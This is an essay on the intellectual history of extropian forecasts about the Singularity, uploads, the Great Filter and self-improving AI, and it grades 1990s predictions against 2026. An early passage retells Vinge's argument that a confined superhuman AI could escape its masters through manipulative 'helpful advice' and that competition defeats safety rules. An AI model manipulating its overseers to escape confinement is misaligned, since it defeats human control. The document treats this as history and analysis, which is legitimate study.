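Vinge didn't believe governments could prevent this, even if all of them were terrified of it. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, so a country that outlawed the decisive step would only make sure that someone else took it. He did not discuss the verifiable worldwide ban that Drexler, whom he cites, had considered.

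Drexler had also suggested that people could confine superhuman machines, or bind them with rules, and examine their results before using them. Vinge replied by comparing a confined machine to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner has a year to think for every 32 seconds of the masters' time, and would sooner or later come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. The masters could ignore any advice they didn't fully understand, but then they would gain little from the prisoner's intelligence.

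Rules built into the machine's mind, like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, had a similar drawback. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than one without them, and that competition would favour the more dangerous machines. His two arguments make a good case that safety measures make a machine less useful. Whether competitors would reject those measures depends on how much usefulness they would lose and how many competitors there are, and he estimated neither.

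Vinge called a mind that was merely fast "weak superhumanity". He doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed through a thousand years of experience, would arrive at a single human insight. "Strong superhumanity" would be a different kind of mind, and he thought most speculation had neglected it.

Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence, through better networks and interfaces, would be safer than building new minds, but by the end of the paper he was no longer sure. One reader told him amplification would create a sinister elite, and Vinge noted that humans have evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be gentler. The bad outcomes he described included human extinction and a world where minds of human ability serve as components of larger ones. He thought people could still influence the outcome by setting the initial conditions, but he didn't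 know which conditions would help.

### The symposium of 1998

Hanson (1998) wrote in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine it properly. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version and got 13 replies. Good, Minsky, Drexler and Freeman Dyson were among those invited but didn't contribute. After Vinge had answered the comments, members of the Extropians list debated them for two weeks in September. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) reprinted eight of the contributions as a book chapter, *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*.

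These critics mostly accepted that a machine could match a human, which Vinge's audiences had usually doubted, but they objected to his claim that the world afterwards would be unknowable. Nick Bostrom pointed out that "the Singularity" combined very fast progress, superintelligence and unpredictability, and that the first two could happen without the third. If nothing could be known about the result, nobody would have a reason to try to steer it. He thought some things were predictable, for instance that a superintelligence would spread through space at a large fraction of the speed of light, and that it would keep the values its makers gave it unless they made a serious mistake. Hal Finney added that butterflies can avoid people without understanding them.

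Hanson argued that comparing humans to goldfish is misleading. Goldfish don't understand humans because they can't handle abstract ideas at all. Since humans can, he saw no reason why they couldn't understand at least the general nature of a cleverer mind if someone explained it.

He also questioned whether runaway intelligence would happen at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine needs a month to make itself 1% more productive. If the next 1% is no harder to find, the improved machine needs only 1/1.01 of a month, and each later step shortens by the same factor. The times add up to 1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + … = 101 months, after which its intelligence would be infinite. But if each improvement is 1% harder than the one before, every step takes a month, and the machine's productivity doubles about every six years without any explosion. If each is 2% harder, each step takes longer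 than the last.

Hanson expected improvements to get harder, because people usually make the easy ones first. IQ scores had risen for a century without accelerating. Design software had kept getting better, yet computer chips went on improving at about the same rate because they had become harder to design. On the list he used the same point against Yudkowsky, who had published a version of Solomonoff's series of ever-faster doublings. Yudkowsky replied that the series was only an illustration and that it left out the most important case, a mind that improves the quality of its own thinking. They were still arguing about this in 2008.

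Max More doubted that superintelligence would follow quickly from human-level AI. He observed that cognitive scientists already have human-level minds and haven't worked out how to build better ones. Even if a superintelligence appeared suddenly, it would need money, experiments, factories and the cooperation of people and companies that work at their own pace. Firms had used computers for decades before they saw much gain in productivity, because they first had to reorganize their work. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", in which enormous improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

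More's argument is a good one about one superintelligence or a few. He wrote that their effect would depend on how many there were and how far they outperformed everyone else. But software is easy to copy, so the number might not stay small. A large population of machines could provide much of the cooperation that More expected from slower humans, although factories and experiments would still take time.

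Vinge still suspected that superhumans would be unknowable, but he found Hanson's "more level-headed view" increasingly plausible. He thought a very fast takeoff was the most likely outcome. The second most likely was a future in which no Singularity happened because programmers never learned to manage very complex software. He said a slow transition would be much safer than a fast one. He worried most about an arms race between two states, each convinced that the first to build a superintelligence would win permanently, and each taking greater and greater risks in the final hours.

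Hanson ended the exchange disappointed, concluding that by "singularity" Vinge meant little more than that big changes will come once superhumans exist, and that Vinge would not defend his views on how fast those changes would come. The objection to unknowability has held up best, since anyone trying to make advanced AI safe has to assume that some of its behaviour is predictable. The symposium could not settle the dispute about speed because the answer depends on how quickly improvements get harder, and nobody there had measured that for self-improving machines.

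### Hanson's copied lawyers

In *If Uploads Come First*, an article for *Extropy*, Hanson (1994) had already considered what cheap copying would do to an economy. He assumed that designing an intelligent machine from scratch would be extremely hard. Uploading might come first, because it requires a good model of single brain cells or synapses but no understanding of how the whole brain works, much as a programmer can move old software to a new computer without knowing how it works. He calculated that an upload in a body 7 millimetres tall could think and move about 260 times faster than a human, and that it would use 16 watts and glow like Tinkerbell.

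Copying would have larger effects than speed. Hanson imagined an upload who practises contract law and doesn't care whether there are more people like her. When someone offers to pay for a copy, she agrees if she expects it to earn enough for a life worth living. The copy can borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its wages. The same reasoning applies to each further copy.

As a made-up example, suppose a copy of an uploaded lawyer costs $10,000 a year to run and the job pays $100,000. Each new copy has $90,000 a year left over to repay its loan, so lenders readily fund more copies. Pay falls as more lawyers compete for work, but another copy is still worth making at $50,000, and even at $20,000. Copying stops only when pay is close to $10,000, with a little extra for the loan and whatever the copies insist on keeping for themselves. A human lawyer who needs $30,000 for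 food and rent has lost the job long before then. If better hardware later cuts the running cost to $1,000, pay can fall towards that level.

A few uploads willing to accept such a life could fill a whole profession with their copies, even though most uploads would refuse. Hanson expected a large fraction of contract lawyers to be copies of one person. The population would come to consist of people who value life even when it is hard. Lenders would speed this up by looking for capable candidates with extreme and pliable values. Hanson also expected selection to change attitudes to death. A copy that ran out of money and lost its hardware might consider this no worse than having been too drunk to remember a party.

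The wage argument depends on competition between suppliers. Suppose employers would hire 1,000 lawyers at $100,000 a year each, 5,000 at $40,000 or 20,000 at $10,000, and that each copy costs $10,000 a year to run. If one upload controlled all the copies, she would make about 5,000, because together they would have $150 million a year left after running costs, while 20,000 would have nothing left. Hanson's argument therefore requires enough willing uploads that they can't conspire to keep pay high, and he expected some copy families to centralize their decisions to keep their wages up.

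Copying must also be legal, or at least hard to stop. A limit on the number of copies would keep wages up for as long as it held. Hanson thought that some country would permit copying, or that people would do it secretly. He opposed delay anyway, because hardware would keep improving in the meantime and the change would then come more suddenly. The first few dozen uploads might then take almost every job. He preferred to tax uploads and copies and give the proceeds to people who lost out, though he admitted that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich.

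A company that owned its uploads would also keep copying them until the last copy barely covered its running cost, so ownership would affect wages less than it affected the uploads, who could be copied without their consent. Hanson feared that thieves would copy them without consent too. Pirates who stole a single copy might make a million enslaved duplicates, so he imagined artificial skulls that would destroy their contents if anyone broke in. He advised against treating uploads as property because people who are well integrated into a society rarely revolt against it.

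Hanson claimed that the change could make almost everyone better off. In the example, total pay doubles from $100 million to $200 million even though each lawyer gets a tenth as much. Ordinary people would gain if they owned shares in the businesses that lend to uploads, so he urged readers to spread their savings. But someone who owned nothing except the ability to work would be ruined unless others chose to share. Hanson also counted the poor copies as winners, because they would rather exist than not. He may be right on the total view, though this economy looks much like the enormous population in Parfit's objection to that view.

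The article grew into a book, *The Age of Em*, in 2016. *Book Review* (2016), on the blog Slate Star Codex, quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, whose usual reaction to Hanson's research is to think it impossible and then to think about it for years. In a talk about the book, Hanson still defended the assumption that AI is hard. Veteran AI researchers had told him that their field had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human abilities in twenty years, a rate at which the whole distance would take two to four centuries. That assumption has failed, since AI now does much of the work of programmers and mathematicians, while no one has uploaded a human brain. The wage argument still holds, because it needs only workers that are cheap to copy and can replace people. Hanson's predictions about uploads' families, fears and loyalties apply less readily to AI, because they depend on the workers having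 human minds.

### Moravec's diver among dolphins

Hanson's uploads compete mainly with one another, but Hans Moravec wrote a paper asking how uploads would do against minds that had never been human. According to Elon University's database of early predictions about the internet, he gave the paper at a library-technology conference in Chicago in 1992, and *Extropy* printed it in March 1993.

Moravec (1992), in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, supposed that intelligent machines would spread through space and turn what they found into computers. He estimated how much room this would give them:

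1. A human brain takes less than 10¹⁵ bits to encode. A simulated body and surroundings might need a thousand times more, which makes 10¹⁸ bits per person and 10²⁴ for a city of a million.
2. The solar system has about 10⁵⁶ atoms. At 100 atoms per bit, they could store 10⁵⁴ bits, enough for 10³⁰ cities.
3. With 10¹¹ stars in a galaxy and 10¹¹ galaxies, the visible universe has room for 10⁵² cities. (Moravec wrote 10⁵¹, apparently a slip.)

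The inhabitants would have to earn their memory and computing time by trading with one another. Moravec thought a human mind would do badly, because it would need a simulated body to stay sane and would have to see data as books or treasure chests before it could deal with them. He compared it to someone in a heavy diving suit plodding among acrobatic dolphins. By his figures, the simulated body and surroundings take up a thousand times as much storage as the mind itself, so a human mind would have to earn about a thousand times as much storage as a mind of the same size that needed neither.

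The human would therefore economize, first by giving up the simulated body and the parts of the mind that interpret the senses. A simpler program would supply only the details the person notices. Later the person might buy better thinking routines from the AIs to replace their own, until the remaining mind was clear, knowledgeable and no longer human. The person would accept these changes to avoid going broke, even though each one alters the mind. By contrast, each step in Moravec's earlier story of the robot surgeon was supposed to leave the patient's mind unchanged.

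Moravec's conclusion assumes that everyone has to work for a living. A human who owned a lot of computing space could rent some of it out and keep the diving suit. This might last as long as the AIs respected property, but Moravec didn't discuss whether they would. He expected unsuccessful minds to shrink and disappear, as companies do, and unlike Hanson he offered no advice on how to avoid it.

He consoled readers by suggesting that the superminds might sometimes recall the human past in such detail that the people in it would live again. Since the superminds could do this many times, he concluded that the present moment is "almost certainly" one of these reconstructions. That conclusion follows only if the superminds actually make many reconstructions and if simulated people have experiences.

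### The Great Filter

If intelligence tends to spread through space, we should see signs of it. Physicists had long puzzled over the absence of alien visitors, often called the Fermi paradox, and in 1996 Hanson began drafting a paper on what it implied for humanity's future. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) describes the steps from dead matter to a civilization that expands without stopping. They are the right kind of star system, molecules that copy themselves, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, present-day humanity and an explosion of space colonies. Nothing around the billion trillion stars in the observable universe seems to have completed them all. At least one step must therefore be extremely improbable, and Hanson called the whole obstacle the Great Filter.

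Subscribers to the Extropians list raised objections from the start. When one suggested that advanced beings might lose interest in space and explore worlds inside their computers, Hanson (1996), in a message headed *The Great Filter*, replied that they would still want more and more hardware. An expansion also probably needs only one individual who wants it. This remains the best reply to theories that advanced civilizations turn peaceful, spiritual or lazy, because such a theory has to apply to practically every group in every civilization. Hanson found that the astronomers who proposed these theories gave no reason to expect such uniformity.

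Humanity may have a great future if it has already passed the improbable step, but almost certainly doesn't if the step lies ahead. In September 1996 Hanson told the list that the second case was "a truly terrifying prospect" for an extropian, and he put the chance of success in it at 1 in 10²⁰. He thought that if the step lay ahead, people should become "obsessively focused" on finding and avoiding disasters.

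Finding life elsewhere would therefore be bad news. Suppose, with invented numbers, that you give a 60% chance that the filter lies in the origin of simple life, 30% that it lies in a later step that our ancestors passed, and 10% that it lies ahead. Then someone finds microbes on Mars that arose independently of life on Earth. Two origins in one solar system practically rule out the first possibility. The other two stay in a ratio of three to one, so the chance that the filter lies ahead rises from 10% to 25%. Fossils of complex animals that evolved independently would push it much higher.

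This was topical because in August 1996 scientists had announced possible traces of microbes in a Martian meteorite. Most researchers now favour non-biological explanations. Hanson also warned that a real discovery of Martian life would mean much less if rocks had carried living cells between Mars and Earth.

The fossil record seemed to be evidence against an improbable step in the past. In a draft passage he posted that month, Hanson (1996) asked why, if some step should take trillions of years, it had happened on Earth within a few hundred million. One subscriber objected that 1.7 billion years wasn't remarkably short, and Hanson replied that his views had already "changed greatly" since that draft. In the finished paper, he answers the puzzle with a model that builds on work by the physicist Brandon Carter.

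Imagine having one hour to open five locks in order by trial and error. The hardest takes 100 hours on average, so you will nearly always fail. Hanson calculated what happens in the rare cases when you succeed:

| Lock | Usual average time (hours) | Average time when all five open within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.24 |

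The two hardest locks take the same time, although one is ten times harder than the other. A very hard lock that opens within the hour is about equally likely to open in any minute, so the hard locks and the time left over divide the hour fairly evenly. Similarly, people exist only on a planet where every step succeeded before time ran out, so one would expect the steps in Earth's history to be evenly spaced, however improbable each step was.

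Hanson read the fossil record as showing roughly seven to nine hard steps, about 300 million years apart. Nine of these, plus a suitable star and humanity's own survival, make eleven steps. If each had a 1% chance on average, the combined odds would be one in 10²², low enough to explain why we see no alien civilizations. He thought most of the filter lay in biology, but he could not say how hard the last step was.

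As Centauri Dreams' *The 'Great Filter' Tackles Fermi* (2008) reports, Bostrom later pointed out that a collapse like Rome's wouldn't count as a filter, since a thousand years of ruin is brief for a civilization that might last millions. A filter has to stop practically every civilization for good. Runaway AI is therefore a weak candidate, because machines that destroyed their makers could well expand by themselves. An ordinary precaution is also unlikely to get humanity past a filter ahead, since most of the civilizations that failed would presumably have thought of it too.

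*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) proposes that evolution favours cooperation and that old societies gain less and less from extra resources, so they may not bother to expand. Hanson's earlier reply applies here, since a few societies that did expand would be enough to settle space. The paper also notes that settlement can't grow exponentially forever, but a sphere of colonies expanding steadily at its edge would still fill a galaxy in a cosmically short time.

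In 2018 Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and the philosopher Toby Ord gave a stronger reply, arguing that the silence is less surprising than it looks. If you think it equally likely that life starts on one suitable planet in a thousand or on one in 10³⁰, you expect a universe full of life on average, but you also give even odds to one that is empty apart from Earth. An empty sky is then mainly evidence that life is rare, and only weak evidence of dangers ahead. This makes Hanson's argument less alarming but doesn't refute it, since the discovery of independent life would still be bad news.

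### The race for the frontier

In March, Hanson (1998) announced a companion paper on the list. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* is about what settlers would be like if expansion did begin. In it, he credits the central idea to a remark by Carl Feynman and thanks Finney, Dai, May, Szabo and other members of the extropian circle for comments.

In the model, "seeds" fly to "oases" such as stars, grow into colonies and launch more seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so the first to land gets it. After enough generations, the lineages that have kept up the highest average speed occupy the frontier, whatever the original settlers wanted.

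Suppose, with invented numbers, that a colony builds for 100 years and then launches 1,000 seeds at half the speed of light towards oases 10 light years away. One seed in 500 survives the trip, so each colony founds two more. The cycle takes 120 years, so the lineage advances at an average of 0.083 light years a year. A hastier lineage launches 500 seeds after only 60 years. Each of its colonies founds just one successor, but the cycle takes 80 years and the average speed rises to 0.125 light years a year, so the hastier lineage takes the frontier. Hanson proves that, in general, competition pushes settlers at the very edge to the point where, on average, exactly one seed from each colony survives and all other growth goes into replacing losses.

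Settlers behind the frontier would also be in a hurry to catch up, so they would take what they could use quickly and leave. Hanson noticed that a region they had passed through might look much like ours, with quiet stars and large unused resources. This is hard to reconcile with his other paper, in which he treats the quiet sky as evidence that no expansion has come this way. Hanson told the list that perhaps a wave had passed and not stayed long. But the model also predicts that settlers would leave rubbish behind, that the most useful kinds of oases would be missing, and that a wall of settlement would be visible in the distance. Nobody has found these signs, and he admitted that the model needed more comparison with astronomy.

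Wei Dai objected that the pressure for speed applies only at borders, so regions might put their resources there and leave their interiors almost untouched. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long but agreed that the question needed a model. *Space races*, a later paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, challenges Hanson's assumption that settlers make short hops, which give selection many generations to work. If settlers can instead send probes over very long distances, they need only a few generations, and the first settlers' values have a better chance of lasting. Patient settlers could also copy the hasty ones' tactics at the frontier and build good lives behind it later, provided the race left enough resources.

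Hanson (2008) restated the problem in terms of coordination. If our descendants compete as plants and animals do, with little cooperation beyond the local group, selection will decide how they treat the frontier. To choose for themselves, they would have to coordinate strongly during the crucial period. Vinge had thought governments could not do this even when they were afraid.

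## How the dated forecasts of the 1990s have turned out

Hanson's models of uploads and settlers describe what he expected to happen under certain conditions, but he gave no dates. Other extropians, and the writers they admired, named specific years, many of which have now passed.

In March 2001, in the thread *Volunteers search extropian archives for bad predictions?*, Randy Smith asked to see all of the Extropian mailing list's failed predictions about when new technologies would arrive. He had tried to collect them himself, but searching the archive took too long.

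### Seven forecasters in 1995

In 1995, issue 15 of *Extropy* ran a feature called "Future Forecasts". Reboil lists its seven contributors as the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, Alcor's president Stephen Bridge, the programmer Mark Miller, Drexler, FM-2030, Max More and Nick Szabo. Maxwell Tabarrok explains in *a double feature on the extropians* that they estimated when people would have indefinite biological lifespans and when there would be "reproducing asteroid eaters", machines that mine asteroids and build copies of themselves. He revisited their answers in a 2023 essay, "Grading Extropian Predictions".

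Neither self-reproduction in space nor indefinite lifespan had been achieved by December 2026, so any forecast date up to then was too early. Spacecraft have brought home asteroid samples, the largest about 120 grams, but nothing has reproduced itself in space. Indefinite lifespan is harder to assess because no one can observe that a person will never die of old age. A workable test is whether the risk of death stops rising with age, and in adults it still doubles about every eight years.

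Two of the seven also made forecasts elsewhere. FM-2030, who expected people to be ageless by 2030, died before that year. In 1993, Drexler told *Wired* that trends in miniaturization pointed to components of molecular size around 2015, when a million 1993 supercomputers could fit in a pocket. Elon University records this forecast in its database. A good smartphone of 2015 could do about as much arithmetic as a few of those supercomputers.

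### Vinge, Moravec and Bostrom on thinking machines

Vinge gave specific dates in 1993 because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results within the next thirty. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, basing this on the steady improvement of computer hardware. History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* quotes his bolder claim that the technological means to create such intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that "shortly thereafter, the human era will be ended."

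In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected cheap machines to have enough computing power to match the brain in the 2020s. He had raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold since *Mind Children*, to 100 trillion instructions a second, because he now scaled up from the retina to the whole brain by volume alone.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue ran at the equivalent of 3 trillion instructions a second, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov applied his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would explain why the two were evenly matched. But nobody had measured that efficiency. If it was one thousandth, the same match would imply a brain thirty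 times as powerful as Moravec had estimated.

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, turned such estimates into a range of dates:

1. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each. If each synapse carries 100 signals a second and each signal holds 5 bits, the total is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which Bostrom gives as 10¹⁷ operations a second. This is his upper estimate.
2. His lower estimate is Moravec's 10¹⁴, which assumes that a program can imitate a block of 1,000 neurons without simulating every one.
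3. The fastest computer of December 1997 managed 1.5 × 10¹². It would take about six doublings to reach the lower estimate and sixteen to reach the upper.
4. With a doubling every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach the lower estimate between 2004 and 2008, and the upper between 2015 and 2024.

The forecast hardware arrived on time. In a postscript of October 2005, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and the American supercomputer Summit passed 10¹⁷ in 2018. Moravec's cheap machines have also arrived, at least for simple arithmetic. In 2025 a graphics card costing about $2,000 could do roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second.

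Bostrom's 2005 postscript also reported no dramatic breakthrough in general AI, although the fastest computer had already passed his lower hardware estimate. His paper had presented a case for superhuman AI in the first third of the 21st century. In 2008 he explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and that, all things considered, he gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance by 2033. *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (Bostrom 2000) had made a looser claim, that human-level machines might well appear within half a century.

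### AI in December 2026

The best evidence on how far AI has come is from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) gives horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is now doubling about every 3.6 months.

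The change has been more abrupt in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year.

Whether this already counts as Vinge's greater-than-human intelligence depends on how much of human ability a machine has to exceed. Bostrom's strict definition of superintelligence requires an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills, and no public system meets it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a 35–65% chance in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would be well within Vinge's window. But another forecast can't settle whether Vinge was right. His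 window has four years left, and the human era has not ended.

Max More is more cautious than he used to be. Prisco, an old friend from the mailing list, reports in *A conversation with Max More* that More doubts large language models will lead to superintelligence or solve ageing in the immediate future. He also expects regulation and culture to slow adoption, as he did when he predicted a "Surge". His point about adoption is stronger than his doubts about the models. Results in software and mathematics make it harder to be confident that language models will stall, though they give little indication of how soon the models could cure anything.

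| Field | Forecast | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI | Vinge: 2005 to 2030 | Ahead of people in parts of mathematics and software, but not in everything |
| Supercomputers equal to a brain | Bostrom: 2004–2008 or 2015–2024 | Reached in 2005 and 2018, by his two estimates |
| Cheap computers equal to a brain | Moravec: 2020s | Reached about 2025, by his estimate |
| Nanotechnology | Drexler: molecular-scale devices around 2015 | No general-purpose assembler |
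| Life extension | FM-2030: agelessness by 2030 | No treatment stops ageing |
| Cryonic revival | Had to wait for repair technology | Nobody revived |
| Space settlement | Seven forecasters: self-copying asteroid miners | None, and no permanent settlement |

A forecaster's score depends partly on whether predictions that come true late are counted. *futurist predictions*, on Dan Luu's blog, gives Ray Kurzweil, the keynote speaker at Extro 5, an accuracy of 7%. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* was more lenient, because some of the software Kurzweil had predicted, such as translation apps for ordinary conversation, did appear some years after he expected it. Counting late successes would not help the forecasts about ageing or asteroids, since none of those has come true even late.

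### Why computing kept its dates

Forecasts about computing could extrapolate from an existing trend. Engineers already made chips, each generation sold well enough to pay for the next, and there were several ways to keep improving them. Bostrom expected the silicon technology of the day to reach its physical limit in about 2007. He suggested redefining Moore's law, the rule of thumb that chips keep doubling in power, as a claim about computing power per dollar, because designers could use many moderately fast processors side by side when single ones stopped improving. Designers have largely taken that approach.

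No one had built even a poor molecular assembler by 1995, so there was no baseline for measuring improvement. No treatment was known to slow human ageing even a little, and no mammal had been revived from cryonic preservation. Space settlement did have a working first step, the 1969 Moon landing, but there were few customers for a second, and launch costs fell little for decades.

A trend also supports forecasts only of the quantity it measures. Sullivan (1996), in *PREDICTION*, warned the mailing list about naive extrapolation and pointed out that even Moore's law had changed, from an original doubling time of 12 months to the 18 that people quoted by then. Drexler based his forecast for 2015 on miniaturization, which was a real trend, but the forecast failed.

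The hardware forecasts predicted when a brain's worth of computing would be available, but not when anyone would know how to use it. Bostrom also made no allowance for the time a mind takes to learn. If a machine as fast as a brain needs twenty years to learn what an adult knows, a machine would have to be 80 times faster to learn it in three months. That speed requires a little over six more doublings, which moves his upper dates to about 2021–2033. This adjustment is made in hindsight, and today's systems don't learn as children do, but the later dates fit events better than 2004.

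### How they expected AI to be built

The forecasters were less successful at predicting the method. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec wrote that imitating the nervous system was slow and that conventional AI had dealt with about a millionth of the problem. He expected robotics to make the fastest progress on the hardest parts. He repeated this view in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, where he expected a personal computer to match human intelligence in less than fifty years. The systems that now prove theorems learned mainly from text and have no bodies.

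Bostrom came closer. He dismissed CYC, a project whose staff had spent over a decade typing in facts by hand, and favored neural networks that learn from experience. He noted that one region of the cortex can take over another's work, as when the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets learned to process vision. This suggested to him that a few general learning rules might be enough. He also foresaw that once one AI had mastered a skill, others could copy its connection strengths and skip the training.

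Bostrom thought the learning rules would have to come from neuroscience, and his "wild guess" was that researchers would know enough by 2012. Engineers already had backpropagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it slightly, but he thought it worked only for networks of up to a few thousand neurons. It also needed someone to supply the right answers, and he couldn't see where those would come from outside specialized tasks.

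In 2012, a team in Toronto used backpropagation to train a network of 650,000 artificial neurons and won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Language models later avoided the shortage of right answers by learning to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in existing text, which already contains the answer. Bostrom had instead imagined feeding his network through video cameras and microphones.

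### Idea futures

Hanson blamed loose forecasting on bad incentives, and he had already proposed a remedy. *Idea Futures*, his first article for *Extropy*, asked whether cryonics was feasible, when assemblers would be possible and when AIs would compete for his readers' jobs. He didn't trust newspapers, journals or committees to answer, because they reward people for sounding confident or saying what is popular. *Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson 1990) had made the same complaint about universities.

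Robin Hanson suggested betting on forecasts. For example, a coupon might pay $1 if a person lands on Mars by 2020, and nothing otherwise. If it sells for 23 cents, someone who puts the chance at 40% expects to make 17 cents on each coupon, so she buys and pushes the price up. The price falls when people who put the chance at only 10% sell. The price at which trading settles is roughly the market's estimate of the probability, so 23 cents means about 23%.

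A bank can issue the coupons without risk by selling them in pairs for $1, since one pays if the landing happens and the other pays if it doesn't. Interest complicates long bets. At 7% a year, a dollar due in 28 years is worth only 15 cents today, so even a coupon certain to pay would sell for 15 cents. Hanson therefore had the bank invest the stakes and add the earnings to the winning coupon.

He also proposed a lottery to pay the judges when a claim attracts little money. Suppose a verdict costs $1,000, the traders have agreed to give up at most 10% of their stakes for it, and the stakes total $200. The bank puts the $200 into a lottery with a one-in-50 chance of winning $10,000. If it wins, the judges get their fee and the remaining $9,000 goes to the holders of the correct coupons. If it loses, all the coupons are worthless and no verdict is needed. On average, the traders lose only the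 10% they agreed to.

Nobody landed on Mars by 2020, so Hanson's coupon would have paid nothing. The price of 23 cents may still have been right, because an event with a 23% chance usually doesn't happen. Testing such prices would require collecting many coupons that sold for around 23 cents and counting how many paid. A forecast that names only a single year can't be tested this way. Vinge improved on such forecasts by giving a window and saying he would be surprised if the event fell outside it, but he didn't attach a probability.

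In a passage reprinted in *quotes betting*, Hanson answered the objection that prices would reflect the opinions of a foolish public. He argued that most people who play commodity markets lose their stake and quit within a year, leaving the minority who know what they are doing to set the prices. He added that anyone who still thought a price was obviously wrong could make money by betting against it.

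Gambling laws kept Hanson from trying this with real money. According to Ars Electronica, the Austrian festival of art and technology, he developed a board game but failed to market it, then developed a play-money game run by email and spent too much time on its internal features. Sean Morgan started a web version, later called the Foresight Exchange, which won the festival's top prize for websites in 1995. Its spokesman, Duane Hewitt, told the Los Angeles Daily News (1995) that it charged $50 to post a claim in order to prevent a flood of questions. Players bet on topics such as the Unabomber and the mass of the neutrino. According to Hanson's web page *Idea Futures*, the exchange later had over 1,500 players and more than 200 questions.

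Foolish traders have less reason to quit when they lose only play money, which weakens his answer about them. Companies such as Kalshi and Polymarket now offer similar contracts for real money. Much of the trading is on sports. Morgan's exchange had refused sports bets because people could already place them in Las Vegas.

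## From hastening superintelligence to fearing it, 1996 to 2008

Vinge, Moravec and Bostrom tried to work out when superhuman machines would arrive, while Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to make them arrive sooner. In November 1996, when he was seventeen, he used *Sites* (1996), a message to the Extropians list, to announce an essay called "Staring into the Singularity". It offered readers an "Interim Meaning Of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" By 2008 he was arguing that a superhuman machine would probably kill everyone unless its designers first solved a hard technical problem. Many of his dated writings from the years between survive, and they show which of his beliefs changed and roughly when.

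### A program that rewrites itself

Yudkowsky got the idea from Vinge. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), he told the list that he had read one sentence by Vinge about the world passing "beyond our understanding" and knew at once how he would spend his life. *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) quotes a version of his "Staring into the Singularity" that was online that year. It used Solomonoff's series of ever-shorter doublings to arrive at the year 2021. The doublings take four years in total, so machines would have had to match people by about 2017. Yudkowsky added that he would "like to do it sooner".

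Faster hardware was only part of his plan. In September 1998 he announced "Coding a Transhuman AI" in *SITE* (1998), and credited Max More with provoking it. More had argued at Hanson's symposium that human-level AI need not lead quickly to anything greater. Yudkowsky answered with the "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can understand and rewrite its own code. In *Singularity Analysis* (1998) he described its growth in terms of power (the computing available), efficiency (how much intelligence the program gets from a given amount of power) and intelligence itself:

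1. The AI uses its intelligence to improve its code, which raises its efficiency.
2. It therefore gets more intelligence from the same hardware.
3. The added intelligence finds further improvements. If each gain leads to another at least as large, the process sustains itself. If the gains shrink, the AI stalls at what Yudkowsky called a bottleneck.
4. At some point the AI can design better hardware, and power starts to rise too.

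Good had imagined a series of machines, each designing the next. Here a single machine can improve itself a great deal before anyone builds a new chip.

Yudkowsky expected the worst bottleneck to come below the human level, where a program has to understand its own architecture. Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, could improve its own rules of thumb but couldn't program itself for new subjects. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI that got past this point would combine human insight with a computer's speed. For example, a cross between Kasparov and Deep Blue could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square, then check a million moves in a fraction of a second. Such an AI might also have a "codic cortex" to perceive computer code as directly as people perceive shapes.

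Yudkowsky thought More's doubt was the best objection anyone had raised. Humans are all about equally intelligent, so perhaps no mind can get past their level. Yudkowsky's own "Algernon's Law" made this harder to dismiss, because it holds that any simple improvement to the human mind must have an evolutionary disadvantage, or evolution would have made it already. He replied that people have never been able to rewire their own brains. A genetic program does the wiring, and it doesn't improve when the person gets smarter. This is a good reason not to treat the human level as a universal barrier, but it doesn't show that an AI would get far beyond it. Yudkowsky admitted that More could be right, then guessed, without real evidence, that a stall at the human level would last ten years at most.

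### Why he was in a hurry

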